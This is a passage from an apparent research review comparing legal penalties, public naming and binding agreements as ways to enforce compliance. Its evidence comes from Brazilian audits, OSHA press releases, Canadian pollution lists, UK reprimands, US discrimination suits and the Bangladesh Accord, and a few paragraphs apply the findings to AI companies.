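A first-term mayor also risks losing the next election and therefore steals less:

e₁ = γ × [1 − βχη(γ/2 + E)]

Here χ (chi) is the chance that voters find out how much the mayor has stolen. E is the value the mayor places on being in office, β is the weight the mayor gives to the future, and η (eta) measures how strongly the chance of re-election responds to what voters learn. If voters never find out, χ is zero, the bracket equals one, and first-term mayors steal as much as second-term mayors.

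The researchers estimated χ from 319 audits in the year and a half before the 2012 elections. If voters had been punishing corruption, mayors with worse reports should have lost more often, but they did not. The estimates of χ were close to zero, both for municipalities with an earlier audit and for those without. Elections could therefore explain almost none of the difference in corruption between the two groups. In the model, nearly all of the difference came from γ, which was 4.04 in municipalities without an earlier audit and 3.88 in those with one. The working paper's main estimate is that non-electoral costs account for 94% of the reduction in corruption.

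The 94% figure covers all non-electoral costs, not only legal ones. These include arrest, conviction and a ban from public office, but also any damage to a mayor's reputation that does not lose votes, such as disgrace among neighbours or worse job prospects after politics. The model does not estimate the legal and reputational effects separately.

The legal interpretation is still plausible, since audits did lead to more police operations and convictions. Hundreds of mayors a year were convicted by the end of the 2000s, compared with fewer than 50 in 2004, and each conviction brought a ban from office of at least five years. The economics research network J-PAL describes the effect as a legal one in its research summary, *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*. But a rise in prosecutions after audits does not prove that mayors stole less because they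 feared prosecution rather than disgrace.

The size of the estimate depends heavily on the model. J-PAL puts the share at nearly 72%, compared with 94% in the working paper. Both figures are imprecise, because only 87 of the 319 audits took place in municipalities with an earlier audit, and a difference in γ this large between the groups would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The model also calculates non-electoral costs as a remainder, so they would include anything else that reduced corruption and was unrelated to elections. The researchers tested two alternatives, that mayors had learned to hide corruption better and that the federal government had sent them less money, and found no support for either.

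A simpler comparison that does not use the model supports the same conclusion. Some mayors went through two audits in a single term, so voters had no chance to replace them between audits. Corruption in their municipalities was 12.7% lower than in places without an earlier audit. Second-term mayors, who could not run again, seem to have improved about as much as first-term mayors, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference.

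Voters may also have mattered little because the agency had stopped publishing the short summaries that served as press releases. It posted only the full reports, which journalists and voters found harder to use. Earlier work by Ferraz and Finan found that voters punished corrupt mayors in the 2004 elections, when the summaries were still available. The near-zero estimate for 2012 may therefore reflect the effect of publishing findings that few people read, rather than the most that publicity could achieve.

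### Announced audits and extra inspections

The chance of a future audit was the same in both Brazilian groups, but other experiments changed that chance directly. Avis and colleagues report that in 2009 the Brazilian agency told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points. Zamboni and Litschig found that the announcement cut the share of purchasing processes involving waste or corruption by about 20%, before any auditor had reported a finding.

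For *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken randomly varied the chance that government auditors would check village road projects in Indonesia, and told the villages before construction began. About 24% of the reported spending was missing, according to the summary by Avis and colleagues, and the certainty of an audit reduced this by 8 percentage points. Olken also tried to increase community participation so that villagers would hold officials to account, but on average this had little effect on the missing money.

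The Indonesian result favours official audits over community oversight, but the experiment did not compare legal enforcement with public naming. Villagers who attend a meeting about a road have to work out for themselves whether somebody has stolen from the project, which is much harder than reading an auditor's finding. Even when an audit was certain, about two-thirds of the money that would otherwise have gone missing still did. Olken thought the effect was limited mainly because auditors tended to find poor administration rather than provable theft.

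More checking can also fail when punishment does not increase with it. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the environmental regulator gave extra inspections to randomly chosen plants. Their compliance improved only slightly. Because the extra visits went to random plants rather than those the regulator suspected, they uncovered fewer of the extreme violations that it was likely to punish severely.

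Doubling inspections doubles the chance of a penalty only if the new inspections lead to penalties as often as the old ones did. The Chinese complaints avoided this problem because each one directed the regulator to a specific plant with a documented violation. Routine audits cover good and bad performers alike, so they may produce many minor findings that no official intends to pursue.

### Applying the results to large technology companies

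The experiments support the prediction that publicity should speed up repairs by technology companies when a regulator already has the power to act and evidence of the fault, but has been reluctant to use them. A data protection authority that has received complaints about a company but has not investigated them is in roughly that position. The experiments offer much less guidance where no law covers the fault, because a public post then cannot embarrass an official into acting.

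Local regulators in China also had reason to respond because they feared that a protest could end their careers, a fear officials elsewhere may not share. A large technology company can also hire far more lawyers and lobbyists than most factories could. Public complaints seem to have worked against some well-connected businesses, since they reduced violations at state-owned plants by at least as much as at private ones, though that comparison is imprecise. But a state-owned plant answers to officials in its own city, while a technology company may be based in another country.

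AI systems can also be harder to fix. A factory manager can switch on a filter and a mayor can stop stealing, but a company whose model gives dangerous answers may not know how to prevent them, and one whose recommendation system earns money by promoting harmful material may lose revenue by fixing it. The Chinese sensors also measured violations hourly against a fixed limit, while auditors of AI systems usually have to devise their own tests, which companies can dispute more easily than a sensor reading.

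The mayors in Brazil personally risked jail or the end of their political careers. A fine on a company falls mainly on its shareholders, and the managers who decided against a repair may keep their jobs. Personal liability for executives might produce effects closer to those in Brazil, but none of these experiments tested it.

Researchers could not repeat the Chinese experiment on frontier AI developers because there are too few to divide into groups. They could randomise findings instead of companies, as Buntaine and colleagues did when they promoted some posts and not others. An auditor with 60 comparable, low-risk findings about the same developer could publish a random 30 immediately and the rest three months later, then compare how quickly the developer fixed each set. But the developer would know that the remaining findings were coming and might fix everything at once. The experiment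 would then show no difference between the sets, even if publicity had caused all the repairs.

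## Regulators that publish names as well as fine

A few public authorities have combined fines and publicity in ways that let researchers at least partly separate the effects of the two. None of the studies in this section used random assignment, so the reliability of their findings depends on how well the researchers dealt with the selection problem.

### Press releases about workplace safety fines

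The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and fines employers that break safety rules. It and its state counterparts reach less than 1% of American workplaces in a year, and the average penalty per inspection is about $4,600. In May 2009, OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. About 1% of inspections reached that level. Each release named the employer and described the violations and the fine, and OSHA sent it to local newspapers and trade publications. David Michaels, who ran the agency from 2009 to 2017, called the policy "regulation by shaming".

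Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) uses the cutoff to measure what publicity adds to a fine. An employer fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, since a slightly stricter inspector could account for the difference, but the first is much more likely to appear in the local newspaper. OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so employers had no reason to bargain for a fine just below it, and Johnson found no unusual cluster of fines on either side. A sudden change in behaviour at the cutoff should therefore come from the publicity, because the fines were nearly the same.

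Johnson looked mainly at other employers. He counted the violations OSHA found over the next three years at workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres of the fined one. Their managers were the most likely to have read about the case.

The regional offices did not follow the rule strictly, so he had to adjust for releases that they failed to issue and for others that they issued below the cutoff. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only about 24 percentage points. Neighbours of employers just above it had 0.40 fewer violations per inspection than neighbours of employers just below it. If the additional releases caused the whole difference, the effect of one release was:

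0.40 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per inspection

Neighbours of employers below the cutoff averaged 2.3 violations, so this is a fall of about 73%. The standard error in Johnson's appendix implies a range of roughly 20% to more than 100% for that fall, so the evidence that publicity had an effect is much stronger than the evidence for the size of that effect.

An earlier version of the study, Johnson (2017), reports checks that found no effect at invented cutoffs or at nearby workplaces in other industries. Before 2009, two regions already used the $40,000 rule, and neighbouring workplaces there improved when a fine crossed it. In regions without the rule, a fine above $40,000 made no difference to the neighbours, so it is unlikely that fines of that size deter neighbours for some reason unrelated to publicity.

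The 2017 version also examined injuries, using inspections that OSHA opened after a death or an accident that hospitalised at least three workers. Over three years, neighbours of employers just above the cutoff had 0.13 fewer of these inspections, or about 47% fewer. Such accidents are rare and the result is only just statistically significant, but it suggests that employers made workplaces safer rather than just making them look better to inspectors.

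### What one press release is worth

Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to deter as many violations as a single press release. Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming*, a magazine article based partly on an interview with him, explains how he reached the number. In the three years after a release, OSHA carries out about 311 inspections of workplaces in the same industry within 50 kilometres. The release reduces violations at those workplaces by about 30%. According to an earlier study, an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%. That gives:

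311 × 30% ÷ 48% ≈ 194 inspections

The difference from 210 probably comes from rounding. The margin of error around the 30% estimate matters more, because it would allow anything from about 50 to 340 inspections. The result also depends on the area chosen, and the 2017 version, which counted only workplaces within 5 kilometres, gave a figure of "at least 40".

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to inspections, because it counts the improvement at the inspected workplace but leaves out any effect on neighbours who hear about the visit. And OSHA cannot issue one of these releases until it has inspected an employer, found serious violations and imposed a large fine. The study shows that publicising a penalty can greatly increase its effect, which is a reason to announce penalties while continuing to impose them.

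### The named employer and its workers

The evidence that the named employers themselves improved is much weaker. When Johnson included all later inspections, employers fined just above the cutoff had 1.40 fewer violations than those fined just below it. But publicity may change who complains to OSHA, and so which workplaces it inspects. Without the inspections that followed a complaint, a referral or an accident, the difference shrank to 0.64 violations, which could easily be due to chance, and penalties were slightly higher at the named employers. That comparison included only 254 inspections. The study is therefore strong evidence of general deterrence but provides little evidence on whether naming a company makes it remedy the fault.

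Johnson concludes that other employers improved because they feared how their workers would respond. A worker who reads that a nearby factory broke safety rules might demand better conditions, ask for higher pay or leave. Unions help workers press such demands. In more unionised counties, a press release reduced violations at workplaces within 10 kilometres by about 1.8 per inspection, while in less unionised counties it had no effect. He found a similar pattern when he compared states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by letting workers refuse to pay fees to the unions that represent them.

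Unionised areas may differ in other ways, such as their politics or their mix of industries. Managers may also have learned from the releases that OSHA was imposing large fines, and so come to think a penalty more likely. Johnson argues against this second explanation by pointing out that the named employers improved too, although they already knew about the fine, but that relies on the weakest result in the study. He also argues that managers who were learning about OSHA's priorities should have corrected mainly the kinds of violation described in the release. In the appendix to the published article, those violations and all others each fell by 0.22 per inspection. That was a drop of about 25% for the first group, which was smaller to begin with, and 15% for the rest. Fear of workers and fear of OSHA could both have played a part, and Michaels told *Safety+Health* that some employers may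 just have wanted to avoid an inspection.

Edwin Foulke, who led OSHA before Michaels, told the magazine that too many things affect safety for anyone to credit a press release. The cutoff comparison answers most of that objection, because other influences should be about equal on both sides of the cutoff. He also doubted that the effect would last, but Johnson's estimates show no clear decline in it over three years. His complaint about the choice of targets is harder to dismiss. An employer with a hundred minor violations and a total penalty of $5,000 would never appear in a release, although its safety record might be worse than that of an employer with one large fine.

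The effect also depended on local newspapers. Small papers were more likely to report a release, and violations fell more where the main newspaper served fewer postal districts. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the study, notes that the decline of unions and local news might weaken the policy. The first Trump administration discontinued it.

### British Columbia's list of polluters

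Johnson's study cannot compare publicity with fines because all the employers near the cutoff were fined about the same amount. Foulon, Lanoie and Laplante attempted that comparison in *Incentives for Pollution Control* (1999), a working paper that became a journal article in 2002. They examined the lists of polluters that Lanoie and colleagues used in their study of share prices. British Columbia's environment ministry began publishing the lists in July 1990 and continued to prosecute offenders, so the same plants could be listed, fined or both.

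The data cover 15 of the province's pulp and paper plants from 1987 to 1996. Foulon and colleagues measured two pollutants in waste water: suspended solids, and biological oxygen demand, which shows how much oxygen the waste will use up as it decays. They used both the daily weight of each pollutant and the compliance rate:

(actual emissions − permitted emissions) ÷ permitted emissions

A plant at 110% of its limit therefore has a rate of 0.10, and a negative rate means that it is below the limit. The researchers then estimated how pollution varied with four kinds of influence:

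Pollution = f(regulation, enforcement, public disclosure, other factors)

Regulation means the stricter rules the province announced in December 1990. Enforcement covers prosecutions and fines, and disclosure is the number of times a plant appeared on the lists in a year. The other factors include the plant's production, location, manufacturing process and pollution in the previous year.

The table gives the estimated reductions as a share of the plant's legal limit. The row for a typical actual fine applies the paper's estimate for fines to the average of the 17 fines the courts imposed. Amounts are in Canadian dollars.

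| Change | Biological oxygen demand | Suspended solids |
|---|---|---|
| One more listing as "out of compliance" | 6% | 9% |
| An extra $4,314 in fines | 1% | No clear effect |
| A typical actual fine of about $34,000 | 10–11% | No clear effect |
| The new rules | 16–17% | Up to 7% |

Foulon and colleagues conclude that the lists probably had a stronger effect than the fines, partly because doubling the average fine would have reduced oxygen demand less than one more listing did. But their average fine of $4,314 is calculated over every plant in every year, including the many years in which a plant paid nothing. The fines that courts imposed averaged about $34,000, and by the paper's estimate, one such fine improved compliance on oxygen demand more than a listing did. The evidence therefore favors the lists for suspended solids, but not clearly for oxygen demand.

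Prosecutions had no detectable effect. Only 17 of the 126 ended in a fine, so plants may have learned that being prosecuted rarely cost them money.

The new rules had the largest effect on the amount of pollution. They cut oxygen demand by about 3,800 to 4,500 kilograms a day, compared with 1,100 to 1,200 for a listing, and suspended solids by 1,300 to 1,900 kilograms, compared with about 1,250. Under the rules, each plant needed a permit to operate and could get one only by installing a second stage of waste water treatment. For some coastal plants, the limit on oxygen demand also fell to a quarter of its old level, and the maximum fine rose from $50,000 to $3 million. Because these changes happened together, nobody can tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

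The lists seem to have worked faster than fines. Plants improved in the year they were listed, but compliance on oxygen demand improved only in the year after a fine. However, plants sometimes have a few bad months and then return to normal. If the ministry listed them after the bad months, they would have appeared to respond to the list even if it had no effect. Controlling for the previous year's pollution does not fully remove this problem, and may add to it if that year was unusually bad.

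The sample was also small, and only one of the 15 plants never appeared on a list, so there was almost no unlisted group for comparison. The study does not show how naming works without a legal threat, because the lists began only months before the maximum fine rose sixtyfold. Foulon and colleagues recommend using publicity alongside conventional enforcement, and doubt that publicity can always replace it.

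Until 1994 the ministry also listed plants that were "of concern" but might not have broken any rule. Companies complained that the criteria were subjective, and those listings had little consistent effect on pollution. Naming seems to have worked better when it reported a definite breach. Many of the plants on the early lists seem to have reduced their pollution even though share prices did not fall significantly afterward, so managers can evidently respond to publicity that investors ignore.

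### Regulation and publicity across Canada

Harrison and Antweiler (2003) studied a wider range of Canadian polluters and gave less credit to publicity. In *Incentives for pollution abatement*, they used the National Pollutant Release Inventory, a public register in which companies report their emissions, to compare the effects of regulation, the threat of regulation and pressure from outside government. The register was meant to strengthen this outside pressure by informing the public.

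Harrison and Antweiler found that the vast majority of the fall in reported emissions came from direct regulation of a relatively small number of polluters, though people often assumed that companies had made the reductions voluntarily. Federal regulation also had strong effects on other sources, while the mere threat of regulation had much weaker ones.

This is consistent with the British Columbia study, in which the new rules also made the largest difference. The two forms of publicity also differed. A national register contains thousands of figures, and readers have to work out which companies are doing badly, whereas the provincial list identified the offenders and stated what they had done wrong. A public database of AI audit results might have as little effect as the register if readers have to work out which companies did badly.

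Harrison and Antweiler also found that companies were moving some pollution out of sight by burying more waste on land, injecting more underground and sending more to other communities. They found that some waste streams were becoming more toxic, and warn that this may outweigh the benefit of the reductions. A regulator that looked only at the total weight of emissions, a compliance measure, would have missed these changes, because companies can reduce the total while the harm stays the same or grows.

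### When promises to self-police are kept

Some regulators ask companies to find and correct their own violations. The US Environmental Protection Agency has run a programme in which industrial facilities commit to this self-policing. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) used data from 1993 to 2003 to study when facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act kept their commitments.

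Facilities were more likely to keep their promises if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Such surveillance makes it more likely that somebody will notice a broken promise. It may also reassure a company that its rivals cannot save money by polluting.

Explicit threats were associated with the opposite result. Facilities that promised to police themselves without being threatened with sanctions were more likely to follow through. Short and Toffel suggest that enforcement can either encourage or undermine a company's own wish to obey the law, much as Ayres and Braithwaite argued. Selection could also explain the pattern, because a company that volunteers without a threat may already have meant to improve, while one that promises under threat may mainly want to end the regulator's scrutiny.

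Companies with poor records were significantly less likely to keep their promises. A companion paper by the same researchers, summarised in Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), found that self-policing facilities on average had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. The improvement was clear among facilities with clean records, but the paper found no evidence of improvement among those with worse records. It also found that regulators reduced their scrutiny of facilities that had promised to police themselves. That saves money when a company usually complies, but it would be a mistake to reduce scrutiny of a company with a history of violations before checking that it had changed.

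Short and Toffel did not test public naming, but their results matter here because a company that has just been named often promises to do better, and outsiders must decide whether to believe it. In their 2010 article, Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional deterrence.

### Reprimands instead of fines in the United Kingdom

While OSHA used publicity to add to its fines, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has used it largely in place of fines when public bodies break data protection law. A fine on a hospital or a local council reduces its budget for services, so it may punish the people whose data the organisation mishandled. In June 2022 the Information Commissioner, John Edwards, began a two-year trial in which the ICO would fine public bodies only in the most serious cases. In most other cases it would publish a reprimand,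 a formal statement that the organisation broke the law. The ICO would also work more closely with senior officials to prevent breaches.

The ICO's *Post-implementation review* (2024) counted about 77 reprimands during the trial, 54% more than in the previous two years. About 80% went to public bodies. The ICO also imposed four fines on public bodies, totalling £1.2 million, and estimated that fines could have reached £23.2 million under its old approach.

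Officials in central government mostly thought reprimands worked. Data protection officers, who monitor whether an organisation follows data protection law, said the risk to its reputation helped them get senior managers' attention. Nearly half of those surveyed in central government reported new or improved processes as a result of the policy.

Results were worse in the rest of the public sector, including local councils, where many officials did not know about the reprimands. Several said that without a serious threat of fines, they found it harder to argue for money and staff. Some organisations gave data protection a lower priority, and some believed for a time that the ICO had stopped regulating public bodies.

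Naming may work when people hear about it, but the review cannot separate the effect of publicity from that of closer contact with the ICO. The ICO concentrated its meetings and advice on central government, so those departments received much more help as well as more news of reprimands. The rest of the public sector faced a lower risk of fines without the same help.

It also measured little beyond what officials said. The final survey produced 22 usable responses from central and devolved government, so "nearly half" means ten people at most. There was no comparison group of similar organisations under the old policy. The ICO's own economists carried out the review, although they had not helped to design or run the trial. The number of complaints and reported data breaches did not reveal an effect, and the economists had not expected it to. The review therefore offers some evidence of policy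 changes inside government departments, but none that fewer people suffered from misuse of their data.

The *Alternative ICO Annual Report* (2024), by the campaign group Open Rights Group, called the policy a "controversial policy experiment" and criticised the ICO as overly cautious. According to Computer Weekly, the group wanted the ICO to use its full powers, including fines and enforcement notices, which order an organisation to take particular steps. Enforcement notices take no money from public services, so they would avoid the ICO's main objection to fines, but the review found that the ICO had made only limited use of them during the trial.

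Edwards decided in December 2024 to continue the policy, although the review had described the outcome as neither a straightforward success nor a failure. He also opened a consultation on when a fine would be appropriate, as Local Government Lawyer's *Information Commissioner to continue with revised public sector approach* reported. Nine respondents opposed the policy and asked for tougher enforcement. One of their main points, according to the ICO's *Summary of responses to our consultation on the revised approach*, was that damage to reputation was not enough to raise standards.

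The final policy, the ICO's *Public sector approach* (2025), reserves fines for "egregious" breaches. The ICO will consider how much harm the breach caused or could have caused, including discrimination by automated decisions. It will also consider whether the organisation acted deliberately or negligently, and whether it had broken the law before. A public body that ignores a reprimand therefore has some reason to fear a fine next time.

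Edwards announced the decision in an ICO blog post, *Regulating for impact with our public sector approach* (2025), writing that the review had "reaffirmed that reprimands drive change". That reading is generous, because the review found limited awareness of reprimands outside central government. He also cited progress in Scotland, where almost half of local authorities had reached at least 90% compliance in handling people's requests for their own data, but he credited this to the ICO's work with the councils, not to reprimands.

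## Consent decrees, licences and binding agreements outside AI

A regulator that wants specific changes, not just a penalty, can write them into a court order or make them a condition of doing business. Private parties can require changes by contract. Researchers have studied such arrangements at American employers and police departments, and in Bangladeshi garment factories.

### How a consent decree runs

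A consent decree settles a lawsuit that neither side wants to take to trial. Suppose a regulator sues the invented loan-scoring vendor, accusing it of unlawfully rejecting older applicants. The regulator might lose, and the vendor might face a large penalty, so their lawyers negotiate. The vendor agrees to test its software every three months, bring the gap in rejection rates below 3 percentage points within a year, and pay for an independent reviewer. A judge then enters the agreement as a court order.

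From then on, the reviewer inspects the vendor's records and reports to the court, perhaps every six months. If the vendor skips a test, the regulator can ask the judge to hold the vendor in contempt, which means punishing it for disobeying the court. The regulator has to show only that the vendor broke the agreement, not that it discriminated. If the vendor complies, the decree and the reviews end on the terms the parties agreed to.

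While the decree runs, it raises q, the chance of a penalty in the deterrence formula, because somebody is checking and a breach is easy to prove. Its terms also make the 3-point gap the measure of compliance, which the vendor could meet while its software harmed applicants in some other way.

Consent decrees are common in American employment law. The Institute for Women's Policy Research (IWPR, 2020) describes class actions, in which a few workers sue on behalf of many, as a primary means of winning court orders that change workplace practices. Many of these cases settle before a verdict through a consent decree, which is a court order. Meta's 2022 settlement over housing advertisements was also a consent decree.

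### Reviews and lawsuits over job discrimination

Workers or the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can sue American employers for discrimination under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Companies with government contracts also face compliance reviews, which work much like audits with a licence condition attached. Department of Labor officials examine how a company recruits, hires and promotes. If they find a breach, they negotiate changes, which may include back pay for workers. The officials cannot sue, but they can bar the company from future government contracts.

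Kalev and Dobbin (2006), in *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, compared compliance reviews and lawsuits at 814 workplaces between 1971 and 2002. They took the race and sex of managers from employers' annual reports to the government, and asked human resources managers about past reviews and lawsuits. About two-thirds of the workplaces had faced a lawsuit and about a third a review. The researchers compared each workplace before and after a review or lawsuit, and adjusted for changes that affected all employers in a given year.

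The table converts their estimates into percentage changes in each group's odds of holding a management job. The periods follow changes in presidential policy, so "1970s" means 1971–1980, "1980s" means 1981–1992 and "1990s" means 1993–2002.

| First event | Effect measured in | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review in the 1970s | 1970s | +29% | No clear effect | +25% |
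| Review in the 1970s | 1980s | +33% | +19% | +26% |
| Review in the 1970s | 1990s | +37% | +30% | +24% |
| Review in the 1980s | 1980s | +13% | No clear effect | +6% |
| Review in the 1980s | 1990s | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Review in the 1990s | 1990s | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Lawsuit in the 1970s | All three periods | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
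| Lawsuit in the 1980s | 1980s | +14% | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Lawsuit in the 1980s | 1990s | +6% | −7% | −11% |
| Lawsuit in the 1990s | 1990s | No clear effect | No clear effect | −5% |

A group's odds are its share of management jobs divided by everyone else's share. At the median workplace, white women held 15% of these jobs. Averaged over the whole period, a first review in the 1970s multiplied their odds by about 1.34:

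0.15 ÷ 0.85 × 1.34 ≈ 0.24

Odds of 0.24 correspond to a share of about 19%, an increase of 4 percentage points. The article gives 18% in one place and 4 points in another, but only the second figure fits its estimate. A first review in the 1980s raised the share by only 1 point.

The early reviews still had an effect in the 1990s, long after the government had relaxed enforcement. From 1981, the Reagan administration carried out more reviews but imposed fewer sanctions. The number of people who received back pay fell from 4,336 in 1980 to 499 in 1986, and the share of violations that led to a negotiated agreement fell from 49% to 33% between 1980 and 1985. Contractors were therefore more likely to be reviewed but less likely to be penalised for what the reviews found, much like the Indian plants that received extra inspections. But the agency had also lost half its staff and its reviews had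 become quicker, so weaker sanctions may not be the only reason the later reviews achieved less.

Kalev and Dobbin think the early reviews had lasting effects because they changed companies' routines for hiring and promotion, while a lawsuit provides an incentive that fades. They cite a study by Wooten and James, which found that leaders of repeatedly sued employers often defended the existing routines or treated each case as an anomaly.

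This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it directly. They held written personnel policies and diversity programmes constant in their estimates, so the lasting effect is what remains after allowing for the most visible routines that a review might have changed. Companies reviewed in the 1970s may also have had more blatant discrimination to correct, or may already have been moving in a different direction from other companies. Many managers could not remember when the first event happened, so the researchers estimated the date for 18% of the reviewed workplaces and 32% of the sued ones, although leaving these out did not change the main results.

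The study counts every position above first-line supervisor as "management", so it shows that women and Black men entered at least the lower ranks of management, but not that they reached senior posts.

### What repeated lawsuits did

A single lawsuit seems to have done little for Black managers, and sometimes made things worse. Each lawsuit, including the first, raised Black men's odds of being managers by about 2.5%. But a first lawsuit in the 1980s also lowered those odds by about 11% in the following decade, so a workplace needed roughly five lawsuits to offset the loss. Among workplaces that had been sued, the median number of lawsuits was six.

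Donohue and Siegelman, whose research Kalev and Dobbin review, offer one explanation, which is that lawsuits increasingly concerned firing rather than hiring. An employer that expects to be sued for dismissing a Black worker, but not for failing to hire one, has a reason to hire fewer Black workers. A penalty on the wrong act can therefore discourage the behaviour that the law is meant to encourage.

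An earlier study of supermarkets by Skaggs found that lawsuits had a general deterrent effect, at least for a time. In federal court districts with a progressive reputation, supermarkets that were sued later moved more women and Latinos into management, and their competitors also promoted more women. After a settlement or award, however, the proportion of women in management fell at the supermarkets that had been sued, so the threat of a costly case may have helped more than its resolution.

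### Court-ordered changes, payouts and publicity

*For Law and Markets* (Hirsh and Cha, 2018) separates lawsuits that ended in a payment from those that ended in an order to change hiring practices, which Kalev and Dobbin count together. Hirsh and Cha studied 171 high-profile sex and race discrimination lawsuits that publicly traded companies settled between 1997 and 2007, then measured changes in the companies' management.

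White women, Black women and Black men all gained better access to management jobs after settlements that required changes in company policy. They also gained after settlements that attracted national media coverage or were followed by a fall in the company's share price. Costly payouts, which a company can make without changing its promotion system, had no effect or a negative one.

This is some of the best evidence that publicity can increase the effect of a legal settlement, much as OSHA's press releases increased the effect of its fines. It does not show that publicity would work without a settlement, because every company in the sample had settled a lawsuit. Settlement payments and press coverage were also not assigned at random. The companies that paid most may have had the worst records or the most stubborn managers, and reporters may have preferred household names, which had more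 to lose from a bad reputation.

Required policies also differ in their effects. *Mandating Change* (Hirsh and Cha, 2017) estimated how court-ordered policy changes affected the same three groups, using a larger sample of about 500 high-profile lawsuits resolved between 1996 and 2008. It found that policies designed to reduce bias expanded opportunities for at least some of the groups. It also notes that complying with such orders and monitoring them can be expensive for employers and taxpayers, which is a reason to identify the terms that work.

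### Federal investigations of police departments

Some US federal investigations of police departments lead to consent decrees. Campbell, who studied a 2011 investigation of the Seattle police, describes these "pattern or practice" investigations as the federal government's main way of overseeing the police from outside.

Their results are hard to judge because the most obvious measure, the number of people officers stop, is ambiguous. If stops fall after an investigation begins, officers may have given up unjustified stops, or they may be avoiding any work that could get them into trouble. Crime figures help only partly because, as Campbell notes, researchers know that more police officers reduce crime but know relatively little about which of their activities do so. It is also unclear whether oversight can reduce police activity without increasing crime, and some studies find that activity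 does not fall.

Publicity may change how a police department responds to an investigation. Devi and Fryer (2020) found that outcomes differed when the investigation followed a viral incident. Officers may react differently when their department faces public anger as well as legal scrutiny. But the reasons incidents go viral in some cities and not others could themselves affect policing and crime. The finding is a reason not to assume that publicity always usefully strengthens legal oversight.

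### The Bangladesh Accord and the Alliance

Bangladesh's garment industry has had both a binding safety agreement and a looser one. After the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in 2013, foreign clothing companies set up two programmes to make their suppliers' buildings safer. H&M, Primark and other mainly European companies joined trade unions in the Accord on Fire and Building Safety. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies created the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. NYU's *Five Years After Rana Plaza* describes how both programmes inspected factories and oversaw remediation.

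The Accord was a contract that the unions could enforce against the brands, with an arbitration clause for disputes. According to Partners for Dignity & Rights (2020), a human rights group, the Accord's governing committee had three brand representatives, three union representatives and a neutral chair appointed by the International Labour Organization. The Accord also published its inspection reports and a list of the factories it covered, so it combined an enforceable contract with public naming.

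The Alliance was not legally binding. According to the trade publication IFSEC Insider, the Alliance offered to make loans available for repairs but did not mention a worker's right to refuse to enter a dangerous building. The head of IndustriALL, a union federation, called it a "pale imitation" of the Accord, but he was not neutral, because his federation represented workers in the Accord.

The Accord put pressure on factories by controlling their access to customers. Anner (2018), in *Binding Power*, notes that it obliged brands to stop doing business with unsafe suppliers. With many brands bound by the same rule (220 signed, according to the news site Devex), a factory owner could less easily replace a strict customer with a more lenient one. For a factory that depended on these buyers, passing the inspections was close to a licence condition. Anner credits this rule, the unions' role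 in governing the programme and the Accord's legal force with creating powerful incentives for owners to renovate.

But repairs were slow. The Ethical Trading Initiative, whose members include many of the brands, reported that after two years inspectors had found 54,432 problems at 1,500 factories. About 20% had been fixed, and two factories had fixed everything. A year later, NYU Stern's *Three years after Rana Plaza* reported that only two of 1,667 Accord factories had completed all their repairs, compared with 24 Alliance factories, or 3% of the Alliance's total.

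These figures do not support the idea that a binding agreement speeds up repairs. But counting finished factories can hide progress, because a factory counts only when every problem is fixed. The Accord's inspectors found an average of 36 problems per factory. If each problem had a 90% chance of being fixed, independently of the others, a factory with 36 problems would have only about a 2% chance of fixing them all. The Alliance's lead could also reflect buildings in better condition or different standards. A fair comparison would look at the share of similar problems each programme fixed at similar factories.

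Later assessments were more favourable. Anner describes the change in building safety as "sweeping", and NYU concluded after five years that the foreign programmes had improved conditions in many factories, although they were not "panaceas". That judgement covers the Alliance as well as the Accord, which suggests that inspections and pressure from large buyers can achieve a good deal even without a binding contract. It does not show how much the Accord's contract added.

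### Who paid for safer factories

The brands signed the Accord, but factory owners bore much of the cost. NYU Stern found that owners seemed unable or unwilling to pay for everything, while foreign buyers were reluctant to share the cost and looked to development lenders for money. It identified more than $280 million in funding commitments for the industry, but most repair plans were still behind schedule.

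The Accord required brands "to ensure sufficient funds are available for remediation", but none of the factory managers whom researchers interviewed for an LSE blog post reported receiving a loan or other help with safety improvements. The researchers could not rule out that other factories had received help. One manager said he resented the buyers' insensitivity to suppliers' problems. The researchers suggest that the cost of safety improvements helps explain why the industry association appeared to oppose continuing the Accord.

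Workers' buildings became safer, but Devex reported five years after the disaster that workers still earned low wages and were afraid to report problems. They also still faced obstacles to organising under the Accord. Anner found that 228 new unions had registered between mid-2013 and the end of 2014, but that the government then rejected a growing share of applications. Progress was greatest in fire and building safety, which the inspectors checked, and smaller in wages and union rights, which depended on other people's decisions.

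### Specific terms, outside checks and further sanctions

The Accord's inspections and its promise of funding suggest why specific terms matter. An inspector can check whether a factory has replaced a faulty electrical panel, but it is much harder to tell whether a brand has ensured "sufficient" funds, because the phrase neither sets an amount nor identifies which brand must pay.

A specific target may help even if the company misses it. American government contractors had to set goals for employing women and minorities. Leonard, an economist whose work Kalev and Dobbin review, found that these goals were the only enforcement activity he studied that significantly predicted increases in the employment of those groups between 1974 and 1980. Employers almost never met the goals. Some may have set ambitious ones because they already intended to hire more widely. Still, the result suggests that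 a missed target does not always mean a decree has failed.

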